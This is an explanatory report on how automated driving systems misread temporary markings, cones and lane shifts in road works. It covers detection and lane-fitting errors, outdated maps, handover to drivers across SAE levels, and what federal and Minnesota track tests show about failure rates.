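# Automated driving in poorly marked road works: uncertainty, failure rates and handing control back to the driver

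## What do road works change, and who is driving at each level of automation?

Automated driving systems do some or all of the work of driving a car on public roads. On a motorway, much of that work is finding the lane and staying in it. Road works, which American sources call work zones or construction zones, are stretches of road where construction or maintenance changes the normal lanes. Crews mark the changed path with temporary lines, cones and barriers, and automated systems can misread all of these. In most cars with automated steering, the driver has to catch the error. A few models have to signal the driver to take back control, and a driverless taxi has to handle the situation without a driver.

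### A lane shift at 65 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph on an American freeway towards road works where the lanes shift 12 feet sideways, about the width of one lane. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual for signs and markings, divides such a site into advance warning, transition, activity and termination areas.

Road works begin with warning signs. On freeways, the recommended minimum distances are 2,640 feet from the first sign to the second, 1,500 feet from the second to the third and 1,000 feet from the third to the shift. That adds up to nearly a mile, or 54 seconds at 65 mph. Ordinary automated driving relies on the next mile resembling the last one, or at least the stored map, and the signs are the earliest evidence on the road that it will not. But a Pennsylvania State University team reported at U.S. DOT's *Automated Driving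 System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024), a meeting of researchers and road agencies, that its project could not rely on signs, particularly at night and in bad weather, and relied more on a high-definition map and radio messages. The car also may not have slowed much, because FHWA advises planners to lower the speed limit by no more than 10 mph where they can. Large reductions make speeds more uneven and raise the potential for crashes.

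The next part is the taper, the slanting row of cones or lines that moves traffic sideways. For speeds of 45 mph and above, the manual sets a basic length *L* = *W* × *S*, where *W* is the sideways offset in feet and *S* is the speed in mph. A lane shift needs about half of *L*. Here *L* is 780 feet and the taper is 390 feet, which the car covers in about four seconds. The time would be about the same at 50 or 75 mph because the taper's length is proportional to speed. A driver who first notices the shift at the start of the taper has 390 feet before it ends, less than the 645 feet that FHWA gives as the stopping sight distance for 65 mph.

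Cones, drums and barriers (channelising devices) line the taper. Their maximum recommended spacing there, in feet, equals the speed limit in mph, so seven cones can mark the entire shift. Software built to detect continuous lines is poorly suited to detecting seven separate objects. FHWA does not allow lane shifts to be marked with the large flashing arrow boards used at lane closures.

Lane markings are probably the bigger problem. In long-term works, crews should remove lines that no longer apply "as soon as practical", so old and new lines can lie side by side for a time. Crews must not use black paint or sprayed asphalt as a substitute for removal, though they may cover old lines with removable tape in the colour of the road. Removal can also scar the surface. A residual marking is an old lane line that is still visible after removal, covering or replacement. Where one remains, a system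 cannot assume that every line on the road belongs to a lane in use. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the chapter on automated vehicles in California's edition of the manual, identifies incomplete removal and scarring as a particular concern because a system that misinterprets them can put the vehicle in the wrong position.

The new lines may be weaker evidence of where the lane runs than the old ones. The dashes of a temporary broken line can be as short as two feet, and crews may use small raised markers instead of paint. Caltrans advises agencies that want to accommodate automated systems to use raised markers only as a supplement, and to consider continuous markings at the start of the works and through lane transitions. Where markings cannot provide a clear path, FHWA requires signs, channelising devices and delineation to indicate it. A system that steers by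 paint alone is following the wrong guidance at such a site, because the cones take precedence.

Lanes beyond the taper may be narrower than usual, so a steering error that would be harmless in a full-width lane can make the car hit a barrier. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of path planning, lists further departures from normal driving: shoulders become travel lanes, entry and exit ramps move, detours do not appear on maps, and workers and construction vehicles occupy unusual positions in or near the road. Some workers also direct traffic by hand. An official from Austin, Texas, told the U.S. DOT meeting that commercial operators of automated vehicles reportedly struggle with human traffic control, and that the city now requires more cones and temporary signs where it would once have posted people.

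The end of the works can also cause trouble. The END ROAD WORK sign is optional, so a system may have to infer that the works have ended because there are no more cones. Austin's official described a collision in which the vehicle behaved as if the works were still there and tried to avoid a lane that had already reopened. The U.S. DOT notes give no technical cause, but an outdated stored record of the closure would produce that behaviour.

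### How often people crash there

Human drivers have trouble with road works too. In the United States, 850 people died in 763 crashes in road works in 2024, down from 905 deaths in 2023, according to FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026). The Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Work Zone Traffic Crash Trends and Statistics* reports an estimated 41,000 injuries in road works in 2024, and that 2.1% of all fatal crashes happened there. The fatal-crash counts depend on how police officers coded each crash, so they include any errors in the police reports.

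Speeding was a factor in 34% of the fatal crashes in 2024, and distraction in more than one in eight. Rear-end collisions occurred in 22% (the categories overlap). These collisions matter for automation because a system that cannot continue may slow or stop in its lane, which puts the car at risk of being hit from behind.

These figures do not give a risk per mile, because they don't include how many road works drivers met or how many miles they drove in them. Sahu and colleagues quote a federal figure of about one death per 4 billion vehicle-miles, but this appears to count miles on all roads, since multiplying it by the 891 deaths they report for 2022 gives some 3.6 trillion miles, roughly the total Americans drive in a year. These statistics therefore provide no direct human counterpart to a failure rate for automated cars per mile of road works.

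### Who must notice, and who must act

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter for road works, and they differ in who must notice that the lanes have changed and who must respond.

| Level | Who must notice | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
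| Driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver | The driver |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system | The driver, once the system asks |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The system | The system |

The standard's names for these levels are partial, conditional and high driving automation. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can drive at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 once the traffic clears. The levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, while legal duties come from traffic and vehicle law.

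A feature also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and markings its manufacturer designed it for. A manufacturer may exclude road works from that domain, in which case the feature should stop driving when it reaches them, but at Levels 3 and 4 the system still has to detect that it has reached them.

At **Level 2**, the most important feature here is lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane it has detected. (Lane keeping assistance, which only intervenes for a moment, falls outside the levels.) At the taper, the system may follow a residual marking and keep steering along the old course towards the cones. This is a silent failure, an error that a system makes without detecting it or warning anyone, so the driver has to see the cones and steer. It may not count as a system failure under J3016, because SAE International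 excludes brief lapses that stem from a Level 2 feature's inherent design limits.

The system may instead lose both lines and switch itself off. Engineers call any end of automated control a disengagement, whether the system or the human caused it. On its *Levels of Automation* page, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, expects a Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

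"Handing control back" is a loose phrase at Level 2, because the system returns the steering but the driver was responsible throughout. The plain-language chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) states that "you are driving" whenever these features are on, even with your feet off the pedals. In an example from SAE International, someone who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

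At **Level 3**, the driver may have looked away with the system's permission, so control has to pass from the system back to the driver. The system must detect that it cannot handle the road works and issue a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving (termed a "request to intervene" in J3016 and a "transition demand" in UN rules). SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At the lane shift described above, a request at the first warning sign would give the driver most of a minute, while one at the first cone would give only the four seconds of the taper. In that time, the driver may have to look up from a screen and work out which of two sets of lines to follow.

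If the system cannot continue and the driver does not take over, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, such as slowing to a stop. The aim is a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Level 3 does not guarantee that the car can reach this condition. SAE International gives the example of a feature that can do so by itself where there is an adjacent shoulder free of obstacles, but not where there is no shoulder. Road works may have closed the shoulder or turned it into a traffic lane, so the car may have to stop in its own lane, where it could be hit from behind.

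**Level 4.** There may be no driver to take over, and passengers have no part in the driving. If necessary, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, either by stopping in its path or by leaving the traffic lanes before it stops. A Level 4 car with a steering wheel may offer control to someone in the driver's seat, but its maker may rule this out to reduce the risk of a crash.

A driverless car that has stopped at a row of cones can still get help remotely. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes remote assistance as giving the vehicle guidance, suggestions or recommendations without directly controlling it. The British standards body, BSI (2023), explicitly excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance &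 Remote Driving* gives a road works example in which construction equipment blocks the lane, the markings seem to lead on to the shoulder, and the vehicle sends its sensor data to a person who confirms that it may drive there.

Similarly, in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped at construction cones at an intersection and called for remote assistance. *User Experience of Navigating Work Zones with Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the incident from one of 38 YouTube videos. Because people chose which videos to upload, the videos show that such stops happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

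The vehicle, not the remote assistant, remains the driver in all of these cases. The assistant answers queries from a distance and cannot catch a swerve as it happens. The assistant also receives no request if the vehicle mistakes a residual marking for the edge of its lane and detects nothing wrong, just as a Level 3 car in the same position sends no request to its driver.

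## Why do temporary markings and lane shifts make the system uncertain?

Lane-centring software detects pieces of painted line in a camera image, fits them into two lane boundaries, estimates the lane's centre, plans a path along it and issues a steering command. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so a mistake about which line to follow can reach the steering uncorrected. Road works can cause this mistake even in good light, because the wrong line may be just as sharp as the right one.

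### From camera image to steering

Most of the evidence on where this chain fails comes from ordinary roads. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of production cars into perception, planning and control. Their term "lane keeping assist" includes features that steer continuously. From OpenLKA, a dataset covering more than 60 car models, they selected stretches where the car strayed more than 0.25 m from the lane's centre or the feature disengaged. In good conditions the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the centre. The researchers selected failures and had no separate category for road works, so their cases show how the chain fails but not how often.

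A line is visible in the camera image only if it differs in brightness or colour from the road around it. On a pale road with white lines, one car in the study drifted 0.4 m right and then 0.8 m left while a large truck was passing on its left. *OpenLKA* (2025), which introduced the dataset, rates white on white as potentially difficult to detect. It rates black on white as high in contrast, though detection may be unstable. Black on white matters at road works because a dark patch covering an old line on pale concrete can itself look like a line.

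The software then picks out line segments, either by searching for edges or with a neural network that labels pixels. Faded or missing paint yields fewer segments. Old lines, scars from their removal and dark covering material can add segments that do not belong to the lane. Detectors can also pick up other edges where paint is missing. In *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014), the software sometimes took the kerb as the lane boundary where there was no right-hand line. The paper describes this as harmless because the kerb is the edge of the lane, but a scar in the middle of a lane does not mark its edge.

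Next, the software fits a curve to the segments on each side, often a cubic, *y* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*² + *c*₃*x*³, where *x* is the distance ahead and *y* is the line's sideways position. A least-squares fit uses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared distances to the segments. If the same fit includes segments from an old line and a new line, the curve runs between the two lines.

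The fit also depends on how far ahead the camera can detect paint. In *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions*, Babić, Babić and colleagues (2022) recorded a median range of 40 m on Croatian roads at night, using an aftermarket Mobileye camera system. The taper in the earlier example, where a lane moves 12 feet sideways over 390 feet, is 119 m long. A camera with a 40 m range would detect about a third of it at a time, and the software would have to extrapolate the rest.

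Many systems also use earlier images to locate the lane. The software in *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) predicts the lane's position in the next image from its position in the last one, so it can keep tracking the lane through short stretches of worn or hidden paint. This could cause errors at a taper, because a prediction based on the old lane favours the old line over one that veers away.

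The software normally locates the lane's centre at the midpoint between the two boundaries. If one boundary is missing, it can estimate the centre by measuring half an assumed lane width from the other. If it assumes a width of 12 feet but the works have narrowed the lane to 10, the car drives a foot off centre, towards the side with no line.

A mismatched pair of lines causes a larger error. If the lane has moved 12 feet to the right and the software pairs the old left line with the new right one, the apparent lane is 24 feet wide. Its centre lies on the border between the old lane and the new lane, where the cones are likely to stand. A simple check on lane width should reject a 24-foot lane. Early in the taper, however, the same two lines may be only 14 or 15 feet apart, and the check could accept them as a wide lane.

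The planned path can limit an error or add to it. Wang and colleagues describe a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that detected the lines clearly at a merge but drifted 0.4 m to the left when the right-hand line changed, and then disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off. The researchers suspect that its planner follows whichever line has not moved. That strategy would not help at a lane shift, where both lines move.

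Steering is the last stage, and limits on its force and speed can prevent the car from following the planned path. In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide. A lane shift is much gentler if the car follows it from the start. On a flat road, sideways acceleration is *v*²/*R*, where *v* is speed and *R* is the bend's radius. A smooth path through the 390-foot taper at 65 mph needs only about 1 m/s². If the system detects the shift halfway along, the car must move the same 12 feet sideways in half the distance, which takes about four times the acceleration and can run into the steering limits.

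This chain doesn't use cones unless designers build that in. Engineers recognised this early. *Recognition and tracking of temporary lanes in motorway construction sites* (Gumpp, Nienhuser and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that used beacons and yellow lines to recognise road works, then tracked the lanes with Kalman filters, which combine a prediction with each new measurement. *Road Boundary Estimation in Construction Sites* (Darms, Komar and colleagues, 2010), a presentation from the car supplier Continental, also notes that raised objects and special markings often define the lane.

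In Germany, temporary lines are yellow and permanent ones are white, which helps a system tell them apart. American temporary lines generally use the same colours as permanent ones, so a system cannot use colour to distinguish new lines from old. A system that detects cones only as obstacles may brake for them without recognising them as the edge of a lane.

### Two plausible lanes

Suppose road crews have moved a 3.5 m wide lane to the right by its full width and left the old lines visible. The software gives the old lane a 55% chance of being valid and the new lane 45%. If it averages the two lane centres, weighted by these probabilities, it aims for a point 0.45 × 3.5 = 1.58 m to the right of the old centre. A 1.8 m wide car centred in either lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side, so at that point it straddles the border between the lanes and hits any cones standing there.

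| Choice | Aim, measured from the old centre | Chance of being in the valid lane | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two | 1.58 m | 0% | 3.0 m² |
| Commit to the old lane | 0 m | 55% | 5.5 m² |
| Commit to the new lane | 3.5 m | 45% | 6.7 m² |

The last column shows why software might average the two lanes. It gives the expected squared error, which is the squared distance from the true centre averaged using the two probabilities. The average of the two lanes has the lowest expected error of the three choices, even though it is the only one certain to be wrong. A neural network trained to output a single path by minimising squared error has the same weakness, even if it has no separate stages for lines and boundaries.

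A single lane with worn markings is much easier to handle than two possible lanes. If the system's errors in locating the single lane's centre are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the middle of the estimate is still the most likely position for the centre. A car that aims there stays between the lines about 97% of the time. With two possible lanes, neither lane's centre can be at the middle of the estimate, but a system that stores only an average position and a spread loses the information that the middle is ruled out.

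If the system commits to the likelier lane, it will be right 55% of the time, provided the percentages are accurate. However, it may then keep following the old lane because its predictions favour lines close to the ones it is already tracking. If it instead chooses again with every image, a small change in the evidence from 55:45 to 45:55 moves its target by 3.5 m.

*Probabilistic estimation of temporary lanes at road work zones* (2012) describes software that builds separate hypotheses from the original and the temporary lines, tracks them over time and estimates which lane is the most plausible. Because it keeps both possibilities open, later evidence can change the odds. Suppose the system detects a cone in the old lane, and a cone there is three times as likely if the new lane is valid. The odds of old to new change from 55:45 to 55:135, which raises the new lane's probability to 71%.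 A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 88%.

However, the car has to keep moving while it gathers evidence. If the 3.5 m shift builds up evenly over the 390-foot taper, a car that continues along the old centre at 65 mph reaches the new left-hand line after about one second. By moving to the right-hand side of the old lane, it can stay inside both the old and new lanes for about two seconds, or longer if it slows down. After that, no path stays inside both lanes, and the system has to pick one, stop or get help.

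It is hard to know which of these methods a given car uses. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that production perception systems are proprietary, so researchers outside the company cannot observe what they detect internally. The example shows what averaging would do, while on I-94 in Minnesota, described below, some cars appear to have committed to the wrong line.

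### When the map is out of date

Some systems also use a detailed map that stores the position of each lane. The map can guide the car where paint has worn away, but road works can make it wrong. *Recognizing Temporary Changes on Highways for Reliable Autonomous Driving* notes that road works alter previously known traffic rules and road geometry. Until the map is updated, it still shows the old lane as precisely as before.

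Suppose the example system's designers assume the map is correct 95% of the time. A map that shows the old lane would then multiply the odds in favour of that lane by 19. Even if two clues had already raised the probability of the new lane to 88%, the outdated map would cut it to 28%, and the system would be confident enough to follow the old lane towards the cones.

The calculation also treats the map and the old line as independent evidence, but both record the road as it was before the works, so their agreement adds much less than it appears to. A better design would give the map less weight once the system detects cones or road works signs, because the 95% figure is for roads in general, not roads that crews have just changed.

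An up-to-date map can still help, as in the Pennsylvania State University project. How much it helps depends on how soon someone records the new layout, and crews may move a lane again before the works finish.

### Crossing a line that normally marks the edge

At a lane shift, the car should follow its lane as the lane moves, but at a lane closure it has to leave the lane altogether. The correct path may cross a solid line, which lane centring normally treats as a limit. Cones run diagonally across the closed lane, and the system has to interpret them as the lane's new edge. If it stays between the painted lines, as is safe on an ordinary road, it drives into the works.

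When merging, the car also has to find a gap in the next lane. Under FHWA's formula, a merging taper should be at least 780 feet long at 65 mph, twice the minimum for a lane shift. A car at that speed covers this distance in about eight seconds. If the system takes four seconds to work out which markings apply, it has about four left to find a gap and move over.

Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, found a similar problem on I-94. They tested four cars with driver assistance on more than 30 stretches of road around Minneapolis, though not every car on every stretch. On the stretch past MnRoad, a pavement test section, the cars needed to cross a broken line and go right. By day, a Tesla and a Toyota both followed the edge line and tried to exit left into barriers. At night, the Tesla did so again, and the Toyota tried to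 exit left until its driver took over.

At the other end of MnRoad, the Tesla changed lanes needlessly at night when a broken line crossed its path. At an intersection elsewhere, dotted lines for turning traffic crossed the cars' path. The Ford's system cancelled, and the Tesla jerked so much that its driver switched the system off. The crossing lines did not affect the two Toyotas, but both cars lost track of the lane at the intersection.

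These individual observations don't give a failure rate, and the I-94 stretch was not a construction site. They are still the closest evidence here to the lane-change problem, because the cars went wrong where they should not have followed the nearest continuous line. They needed to cross only a broken line, which drivers may normally cross, and a system that will not do that is unlikely to cross a solid one.

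### Uncertainty from poor images

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input, such as glare, rain or worn paint. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, for instance because its training data contained few layouts like the one ahead. A perfect image of the same scene would remove only the aleatoric uncertainty. The two-lane problem can be almost entirely epistemic, because a system may detect every line and cone clearly without having learned which of them takes precedence.

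Yang and colleagues measured the effect of poor markings in 39,800 seconds of driving by 13 production models, using a separate windscreen camera running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Openpilot's confidence in the lane line was low in 8% of seconds on clear markings, 13% on faded ones, 18% on markings with low contrast and 24% where something hid the markings. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for speed, traffic and other conditions. Speed had a much stronger association with confidence, and the odds of low confidence fell by 85% for each increase of about 30 km/h. The raw percentages may therefore partly reflect where the poor markings were, as well as their condition.

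Wang and colleagues concluded more firmly that faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the dominant factors in lane-keeping failures. They looked at steering errors and disengagements instead of low confidence, which may explain some of the difference. Both studies used OpenLKA's collection of difficult driving, so neither is an independent check on the other. Their percentages would probably be lower on everyday journeys.

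At night, detection depends partly on retroreflectivity, a measure of how much headlamp light a marking returns towards the car. Babić and colleagues tested this on 120.8 km of rural Croatian roads during one dry night. They divided the roads into 50 m sections and compared each section's retroreflectivity with the Mobileye system's rating of detection quality, which runs from 0 to 3. Of the sections rated 2 or 3, 95% had a retroreflectivity of at least 54.5 mcd/lx/m² (millicandelas per lux per square metre). Of those rated 3, 95% had at least 88 mcd/lx/m².

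Of the sections at or above the lower value, 9% still failed to reach a rating of 2. Detection range was significantly shorter below 100 mcd/lx/m², but increases above that level made no significant difference. *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* gives Norway's minimum requirement for freeways and county roads as 100 or 150 mcd/lx/m², depending on traffic. A road that meets this requirement is comfortably above both Croatian thresholds. The Croatian test covered only white painted centre lines 15 cm wide, so its thresholds may not apply to temporary tape or raised markers.

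Darkness alone does not necessarily make lane detection worse. Babić and colleagues cite an Australian study in which cameras generally detected lanes less well by day, because daylight revealed more visual clutter and well-maintained lines stood out more under headlamps. Pike and colleagues also found that a Mobileye system detected lines from farther away at night on a Minnesota test road. An older study reviewed in the Croatian paper found much worse performance at night, so the effect of darkness probably depends on both the camera and the condition of the paint.

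The Minnesota project also tested line design on a closed course in Texas. Detection of ten-foot dashes was better with 30-foot gaps than with 40-foot gaps, both by day and at night. The first pattern has paint on 25% of its length and the second on 20%. A temporary line with two-foot dashes every 40 feet has paint on only 5% of its length, far below anything in the test.

Line width had less effect than the team expected. On the closed course, six-inch lines did about as well as four-inch lines at night and worse by day. On open roads they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pike and colleagues still recommend six inches. They did not test wider lines where the camera receives conflicting signals, including in road works and near residual markings, but they reasonably expect them to help there.

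The results for contrast were clearer. On a Texas highway, white dashes followed by black ones gave better tracking than white dashes alone or with black borders, with or without sun glare. Glare worsened tracking with every type of marking. The evidence on wet roads is weaker. Yang and colleagues found 18% higher odds of low confidence on wet surfaces, but the confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 95% higher. Wang and colleagues describe spray and snow hiding lines but give no separate failure rate for either.

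### Uncertainty from unfamiliar layouts

Better paint and cameras do less to reduce the second kind of uncertainty. In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) explain that barriers, signs and work vehicles vary with the type of work and the city, and that their arrangement does not follow the usual layout of lanes and pavements. Training data has often contained few examples of road works. They report that nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has only 19 sequences with them. Companies that run driverless fleets also have their own recordings, so their systems may have learned from more examples than public datasets contain.

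To fill part of this gap, Ghosh and colleagues collected and labelled 7,416 images from 18 American cities. They first tested two general-purpose detectors, which are meant to find any object a user names. These scored 2.9 and 4.2 for average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Two versions of a detector trained on the new images scored about 30, which is much better but still leaves many errors. Nearly all the photographs show daytime scenes without bad weather, so poor images cannot explain the low initial scores.

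An automated car has to detect the objects in road works and also track how the scene changes from one image to the next. In one sequence from the dataset, a worker holds up a STOP sign, then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes, to show that the way is open. The car has to connect the two images to respond correctly. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) criticises most existing methods for treating each image separately and not distinguishing between approaching, entering, driving through and leaving the works. Without that distinction, a system may detect the same cone in two images but be unable to determine whether the lane is about to close or has just reopened.

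A system can also recognise a marking without knowing what it requires under local rules. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) supports this point. It tested nine models that combine images and language on 5,053 driving questions from six countries, and attributes most errors to missing knowledge of local rules rather than to misreading the scene. The questions covered driving in general, so the result gives no error rate for road works.

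Ghosh and colleagues also trained software to predict a drivable path through road works from an image. 75.3% of the predicted paths were within half a degree of the recording vehicle's route, but only 53.6% of the predicted end points were. Half a degree is about 0.9 m sideways at 100 m, slightly more than the room on either side of the car in the two-lane example.

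## How often do automated vehicles fail in road works when tested?

Ghosh and colleagues' figure of 53.6% accurate end points comes from software working on recorded images, so it does not show how often a car fails on the road. A failure rate for road works is the number of failures divided by the number of road works the vehicles encountered or the miles they drove in them. The rate also depends on whether testers count as a failure every disengagement, every time the driver had to intervene, or only the times when the car left its lane or hit something.

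A failure rate can change a hundredfold depending on whether it counts all miles driven or only those in road works. Suppose a car fails four times in 200 road works, each half a mile long. It has failed at 2% of the sites, or once every 25 miles of road works. If the car drove 10,000 miles in total, the rate over all miles is one failure every 2,500 miles, a figure that mostly reflects how rarely the car drove through road works.

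Public statements are usually less exact. According to Transportation Today, Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, wrote in a grant application that automated vehicles do not perform well in road works and often need human intervention. In December 2025, the Federal Highway Administration's *Work Zone Management for Light Vehicles Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* still described road works as a challenge for automated driving. Both agencies think there is a problem, but PennDOT's "often" could mean one site in two or one in fifty.

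None of the tests below gives a failure rate per site or per mile for road works on public roads. Companies testing automated vehicles in California have had to report disengagements and test miles to the state, but calculating a rate for road works would require the miles each company drove in road works, not its total test miles. Disengagements are also an uncertain measure of failure, because a cautious test driver may take over before the car has done anything wrong.

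Companies may also keep their vehicles away from difficult sites. At the U.S. DOT meeting in February 2024, an official from Austin, Texas, said the city asks operators to avoid certain areas and tells them about active road works. After two incidents at the same place, the city and the operator inspect it together, and the operator may agree to stop driving there. The vehicles had a top speed of 35 mph at the time, which kept them off freeways. These sensible precautions also mean that the hardest sites are missing from the driving data, so a low number of incidents could mean either that the vehicles handle road works well or that they seldom enter them.

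Minnesota Transportation Research's *Thousand-mile trek collects data on Minnesota’s readiness for automated vehicles* (2023) describes a drive in which people controlled two research vehicles, with the automated features disabled, while onboard systems collected data. Researchers can use such data to locate poor markings, but not to determine how often automated steering would have failed on them.

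### The federal track test of 2020

The most detailed counts come from a test track near East Liberty, Ohio. In the week of 6 July 2020, engineers working for FHWA drove two production cars with Level 2 features through simulated road works there. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, identifies the cars only as A and B. Car A used one forward-facing camera for control, while car B had eight cameras. Both also had radar. The test is now more than six years old, so its results don't show how the latest models perform.

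In one scenario, barrels on both sides of the lane guided the cars a full lane to the left, across a solid line. The cars approached at 45 mph with lane centring and adaptive cruise control on. The barrels stood 30 feet apart, and the federal manual recommends a maximum of 45 feet on a taper at that speed, so the cars had more barrels to detect than they might on a real road. A car completed the run if it followed the barrels to the end without hitting any, the driver did not take over and the system did not disengage.

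In another scenario, only painted lines marked a lane closure on a curve. A solid white line cut across the lane from the left, and the cars had to move right over a broken line without crossing the solid one.

| Conditions | Car A, barrels | Car B, barrels | Car A, lines | Car B, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 0 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wet, daylight | 0 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
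| Wet, night | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Crosswind, daylight | 0 of 10 | 10 of 11 | – | – |
| All runs completed | 0 of 37 | 22 of 39 | 22 of 29 | 18 of 28 |

Car A detected none of the barrels. It followed the painted lines towards them, and the test driver had to prevent a collision. Its lane centring disengaged in all 37 runs, but in the crosswind runs it did so without alerting the driver. A Level 2 driver has to catch this kind of silent failure by watching the road.

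Car B detected the barrels in all 39 runs and slowed from 45 to 25 mph as soon as it recognised the first one, but it failed to get through in 17 runs. On the wet track at night, it came close to the right-hand barrels just after the taper every time, and the driver had to intervene. To get through, the car also had to treat the barrels as the edge of its lane and steer accordingly.

Lane centring disengaged in 14 of car B's 17 failures and stayed on in the other three. In one of those, the test driver waited to see what would happen, and the car steered into the barrels. A tester who counted only disengagements would have missed that collision.

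When the closure was marked by lines, Car A completed most of its runs, and its lane centring disengaged in all seven that it failed. Car B failed all ten dry runs. It detected the closing line each time, but crossed it by more than five feet and moved on to the left shoulder with lane centring still on. Oddly, it completed all 18 runs on the wet track. In the nine wet runs in daylight it first strayed slightly over the solid line, so a stricter tester would have counted those as failures too, but it did not stray in the wet runs at night.

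At the start of their chapter on the summer tests, Boyapati and colleagues state that car B changed lanes smoothly at this closure in all weather and light conditions, but their detailed results show that it failed every dry run. Across the barrel and line scenarios, 13 of car B's 27 failures happened without a disengagement.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as a failure. Under the test plan, a car was expected to disengage and return control to the driver if it recognised that it was outside its operational design domain. Car B sounded a chime in some of its unsuccessful runs. This is a reasonable response from a Level 2 car if the driver has enough time to steer, even though the car has not completed the manoeuvre, but a chime just before the barrels is of little use. The published counts group early and late chimes together. Boyapati and colleagues also state that they did not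 aim to rate the cars' safety or assign a pass or fail.

The same cars did much better when the road had only a stray mark or a missing line. In 55 runs past dark brake marks that veered out of the lane, some of them made with black tape, neither car followed the marks. In another 58 runs, the left-hand line disappeared for more than 100 feet, and the cars stayed in their lane in all but one. In that run, which took place at night, car A disengaged, displayed a request for driver input and drifted left. The researchers calculate that it would have left the road within a second if the driver had not intervened.

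The cars succeeded in 112 of 113 runs with brake marks, compared with 22 of 76 with barrels. Like the scars left by line removal, brake marks are dark streaks that lead out of the lane, but in this test the true lane lines were still there. The barrel scenario was harder because the cars had to ignore a clearly visible line and steer across it.

### Why these counts are not road rates

Engineers drove car A past the same barrels 37 times. After the first few failures, another run under the same conditions added little information about how the car would do elsewhere. If they had instead picked 37 road works at random and the car had failed at all of them, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate at such sites was at least 92%.

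Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of independent runs, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. For 37 runs, the effective number is 37 if *ρ* is 0, about two if *ρ* is 0.5, and one if *ρ* is 1. Car B failed all ten dry runs at the painted closure and completed all 18 wet ones, which suggests a high correlation within each set of conditions. These 28 runs are therefore closer to three independent observations, one for each set of conditions.

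Car B's overall success rate of 56% in the barrel scenario also depends on how many runs the team made in each set of conditions. If the car performed on real roads as it did on the track, it would succeed 22% of the time if it met half of its road works in dry daylight and half on wet roads at night, and 80% of the time if it met them all on wet roads by day. To estimate its success rate on real roads, one would need to know how often drivers meet each set of conditions and how many real sites resemble the barrel scenario.

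Even the differences between conditions are hard to interpret. Car B completed 10 of 11 barrel runs in a 40 mph crosswind but only 4 of 9 without it. Wind is unlikely to have helped the car find its lane, so the gap may be due to chance or to something the team did not control, such as a change in the light between the two sets of runs. Boyapati and colleagues concluded that no single condition had a consistent effect across the summer scenarios.

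The team also closed the track to other traffic, so car B never had to merge into a gap or risked being hit from behind when it slowed to 25 mph. The test drivers had trained in handling cars at the limits of control and knew where the barrels were. Their interventions show that the cars needed help, but we can't tell from them how many ordinary drivers would have intervened in time.

The project also used a prototype Level 3 vehicle, but only in its winter tests, which had no road works. The track test is therefore evidence only about Level 2. It shows that the failure could happen with production cars in good weather, and could happen every time. That is enough reason for a carmaker or road agency to investigate, even without a failure rate.

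### Newer tests in Minnesota

Minnesota has run several tests on the closed track at MnROAD, including one with a 2021 Chrysler Pacifica minivan that researchers had fitted with extra sensors. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Minnesota Roads* (2023), the minivan did not detect temporary lane markings in automated mode and could not operate where markings conflicted.

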